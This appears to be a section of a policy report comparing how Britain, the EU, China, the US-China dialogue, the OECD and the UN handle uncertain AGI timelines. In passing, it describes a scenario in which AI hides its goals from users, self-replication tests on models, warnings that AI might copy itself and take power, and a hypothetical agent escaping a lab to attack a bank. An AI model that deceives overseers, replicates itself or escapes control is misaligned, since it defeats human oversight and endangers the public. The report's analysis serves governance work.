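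AI had changed so much by the time the Government Office for Science published its earlier scenarios that it soon replaced them. *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026, has five new scenarios, which the office wrote with the AI Security Institute and the science ministry. AI progress slows in two of them and continues at about its recent pace in another two. In the fifth, "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at virtually all mental tasks from 2029 and hides its goals from the people using it.

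The new report says AGI could come well after 2030 if it needs a fundamentally different design, or before 2030 if companies can scale up current methods quickly enough. It gives no probability for either case. It also advises policymakers not to "over-fixate" on AGI, because people disagree about what the term means and AI could transform society before anyone builds AGI.

Departments can use the scenarios to test a policy by asking whether it would work in each future, where it would fail and what they would have to measure to know which future was coming. The scenarios leave out any new action by the British government, so a department can add its own policy and see what changes. An education ministry, for instance, could ask whether a new computing course would still help school-leavers if companies stopped hiring junior programmers.

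The health department's use of the scenarios shows how the method can go wrong. The department assumed that advanced AI would exist and kept only the three scenarios in which progress continues or takes off. This helped it look for strain on the health service, but a policy that works in all three scenarios could still waste money if progress slows.

None of Britain's five scenarios includes a real stall in AI progress. Even in the slowest ones, AI writes nearly all code by 2030 and outperforms experts in cybersecurity. A department that tested a policy against all five would not learn how the policy would perform if AI barely improved, a possibility the Canadian workshop did consider.

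Britain also measures AI directly. The government's AI Security Institute, set up in 2023, tests leading models for dangerous abilities. In December 2025 it reported on tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers. Success rates had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. Officials can see from these results that one part of the Take-Off scenario is becoming more plausible, without having to forecast AGI. But the tests took place in controlled conditions, so they do not show that a model could escape from a well-defended company.

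Governments can also check the scenarios against measurements. The Government Office for Science reports that the length of software tasks the best models could complete about half the time grew from roughly four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is about 7.5 doublings in 23 months, or one every three months. The same report's evidence annex gives a doubling time of about seven months, based on older research covering a longer period.

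In the scenarios where progress continues, AI can do tasks that take a person a month or more. One of them, "Transformation Economy", dates this ability from 2029. On software tasks, both trends would reach it sooner. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings from 12 hours. Models would get there in early 2027 at three months per doubling, or in spring 2028 at seven. The office has a good reason for caution, because success at software tasks may not carry over to other work. But a department that relied on 2029 could have less time than it thought.

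British officials have few powers to act on what they find. The Labour Party won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models, but by autumn 2026 Parliament had not passed such a law. The institute depends on companies agreeing to give it access. If a test showed that a model was dangerous, the institute could warn ministers and the developer, but it could not itself stop the release.

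### The EU's duties for present models

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, avoids the question of when AGI will arrive by regulating models according to their present abilities. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

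Developers can estimate this number before they start training:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the words and parts of words in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. Doubling the data to 20 trillion tokens raises the total to about 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above it.

The developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It then has to test the model for serious risks, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

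This arrangement has most of what a trigger needs, and it doesn't depend on a forecast of when AGI will arrive. The warning sign is the amount of computation used to train a model, which the developer measures, and crossing the threshold brings specific duties. The Commission can change the threshold as technology improves. It can also apply the duties to a model below the threshold that it considers just as capable, which partly solves the problem, described earlier, that a fixed limit misses models trained more efficiently.

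The threshold gives little warning of AGI, though, because many models had already crossed it by 2025. An ordinary chatbot and an AGI could be in the same legal category. The Commission's code of practice, published in July 2025, makes finer distinctions. Companies that sign it define levels of danger for risks such as loss of control, and estimate when they will develop a model that reaches a higher level than any they already have. This is close to the advice to forecast specific capabilities, and no American arrangement requires it. But signing is voluntary, Meta refused to sign, and the companies make the estimates themselves.

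The Act also has gaps that matter for national security. It does not cover AI used only for military or defence purposes. Its duties mainly apply to models that companies put on the European market, so some or all of them might not apply to an AGI that a developer kept for its own research.

EU leaders sometimes talk about dates. In a speech on the EU's next long-term budget in May 2025, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050, but now expected it in 2026. She used this to argue for a flexible budget, since nobody could know what technology would look like by the end of a seven-year plan. Her argument for flexibility would be just as strong if the date were anywhere between 2026 and 2050.

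The EU has no official scenario exercise on AGI as prominent as Canada's or Britain's. The closest equivalent is *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. It sets out five scenarios for making decisions under deep uncertainty, including one in which AI's abilities level off. Officials can test the AI Act against them, but the scenarios are not the EU's own planning assumptions.

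### China's dates for adoption

China's main AI plan sets dates for adopting AI, not for reaching AGI. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" policy for spreading AI through industry, science, public services and daily life. The policy targets more than 70% adoption of new AI devices and agents by 2027, more than 90% by 2030, and an economy and society built around AI by 2035.

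Like the American commission's 2021 deadline for an "AI-ready" Pentagon, these targets would still make sense if AGI never came. If it did come, adoption could help China use it, because workers and managers would already know how to work with AI. Adoption could also increase the harm from an AI that escaped control, because more factories and power stations would be connected to it.

AGI appears in official Chinese texts. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's main leadership body, called for attention to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng* and preventing its risks. This is the usual Chinese term for artificial general intelligence, but it can also mean the general-purpose AI that companies already sell. A foreign analyst could therefore read the statement as a plan to build AGI or as support for better chatbots, which is one reason it is hard to tell whether China is racing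 to build AGI.

Chinese officials have been more explicit about loss of control. The first version of the country's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2024, warned that future AI might gather resources on its own, copy itself and try to take power from people. Version 2.0, published a year later, makes preventing loss of control one of its main principles. It also says organisations should judge a system's risk by how capable it is, where they use it and how widely. A hospital could assess a diagnostic system this way today and again when a more capable version comes out.

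The framework gives no date for AGI, no probability of loss of control and no test for when a system has become too dangerous to run. It is also guidance, not law. China's binding rules mostly cover products that companies offer to the public and often have to register with regulators. Like the EU's approach, these rules could miss an AGI built in secret, and outsiders would be even less likely to find out about one in China than in the EU.

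### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China have also begun to talk directly. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on 21 September that officials had discussed AI during trade talks. A few days later Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, and the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that the two countries had also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

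The dialogue's name is misleading because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or "SI", for AI of every kind. The name does not show that either government expects superintelligence soon. Stan reported that both leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but China's own statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". When the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke about the dialogue in November, the Russian state outlet Sputnik explained his term "SI" as "superintelligence".

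Bessent gave the fullest account of the dialogue's aims. In Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he said the two countries were setting up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents. He also expected them to share the best ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command. All of these are useful no matter when AGI arrives. If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and attacked a Chinese bank, a prompt warning could stop China from treating the attack as an act of war. Players in RAND's exercises wanted such a channel.

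The channel will work only if both sides know when to use it. Neither government has published a definition of a serious incident or a deadline for reporting one. OpenAI was slow to tell Australia about the Medicare break-in, and a government would have even more reason to delay telling a rival, because a report might reveal how advanced its own best model was. The dialogue grew out of trade talks, so a tariff dispute could plausibly interrupt it.

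Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Before leaving for China, Bessent said the countries should have no illusions about their differences and would advance the dialogue there, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Afterwards he told CNBC that the leaders had agreed people must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, from the US government-funded VOA, reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. It describes an understanding between the two presidents rather than a formal session of the dialogue.

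In November 2024 Xi had agreed with President Joe Biden that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put the agreement in writing. The new understanding seems to cover many more decisions but is much vaguer. For example, an officer who approves a hundred targets a minute from a computer's list is "involved", although nobody could check each target in that time. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that there were still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start or worsen a war. The two governments could begin by working through some scenarios together, as the Canadians did on their own.

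### International ranges for AI progress

International bodies have also avoided choosing a date. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, describes four possible paths for AI. These range from stalled to accelerated progress and are based on expert opinion and the OECD's trial measures of AI capability, according to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*. The work fed into the International AI Safety Report 2026, which states that progress by 2030 could plausibly slow or level off, continue at its present rate, or speed up dramatically if AI begins to accelerate AI research.

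The similar ranges from Canada, Britain, the OECD and the safety report are not independent findings. Hamish Hobbs, the first author of the OECD paper, was among the outside experts who advised on or reviewed the British scenarios. Duncan Cass-Beggs, who co-wrote the Canadian report, used to run the OECD's foresight work. The British and Canadian reports both rely on METR's measurements, and the British one also cites the safety report. If METR's software tasks do not represent other kinds of work well, several of these exercises could be wrong in the same way.

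They also share a horizon of 2030. A short horizon avoids the less reliable forecasts for later years, but most of the forecasts described earlier put AGI's median date after 2030. The secure computing site from the earlier example would open only in 2033, so none of the 2030 scenarios would show whether it was useful. The British report adds a short outlook to 2040 for each scenario, which helps somewhat, though it comes with a warning that the outcomes become much more uncertain.

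The most direct work on AGI at the United Nations comes from the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, a group of former assembly presidents with no power to act. The council asked a panel of experts to study AGI, and in May 2025 the panel reported that AGI might arrive within the decade. It wanted the assembly to hold a special session on AGI and to consider an observatory to watch for it, a system for certifying safe AGI, an international convention and a UN agency. The observatory would make sense on almost any timeline because it could start small.

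In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a regular dialogue among governments and a scientific panel of 40 experts to report each year on AI's risks and opportunities. A yearly report can follow changes in the evidence better than a single forecast, although AI can change a great deal in a year. The assembly limited the panel to non-military matters, so the panel cannot study some of the dangers that most worry defence planners. Stronger UN rules would face American opposition. VOA reported that in Shenzhen Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

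| Planner | Method | Treatment of timing | Legal force | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Scenario workshop | AGI or superintelligence possible within five years, with no probabilities | None | Chose scenarios to expose neglected dangers, and left out a lasting AGI |
| Britain | Scenarios and tests of models | AGI possible before or well after 2030, with regular measurement of progress | None for the scenarios, and voluntary access for testing | Cannot compel companies to act on a bad result |
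| European Union | Duties for models above a computation threshold | No date needed, because duties begin when a model qualifies | Binding, with fines | May miss military AI and models kept inside a company |
| China | Adoption targets and safety guidance | Dates for adoption in 2027, 2030 and 2035, but none for AGI | Binding rules for public products, but only guidance on loss of control | No public test for when a system is too dangerous |
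| US-China dialogue | Incident warnings and shared testing practices | No date needed | None known | No published definition of a serious incident |
| OECD and International AI Safety Report | Ranges of possible progress | From a stall or slowdown to rapid acceleration by 2030 | None | Overlapping evidence, and little on the years after 2030 |
| United Nations | Expert panels and talks among governments | One panel thought AGI possible within the decade, while the new scientific panel reports yearly | None | The yearly panel cannot study military AI |
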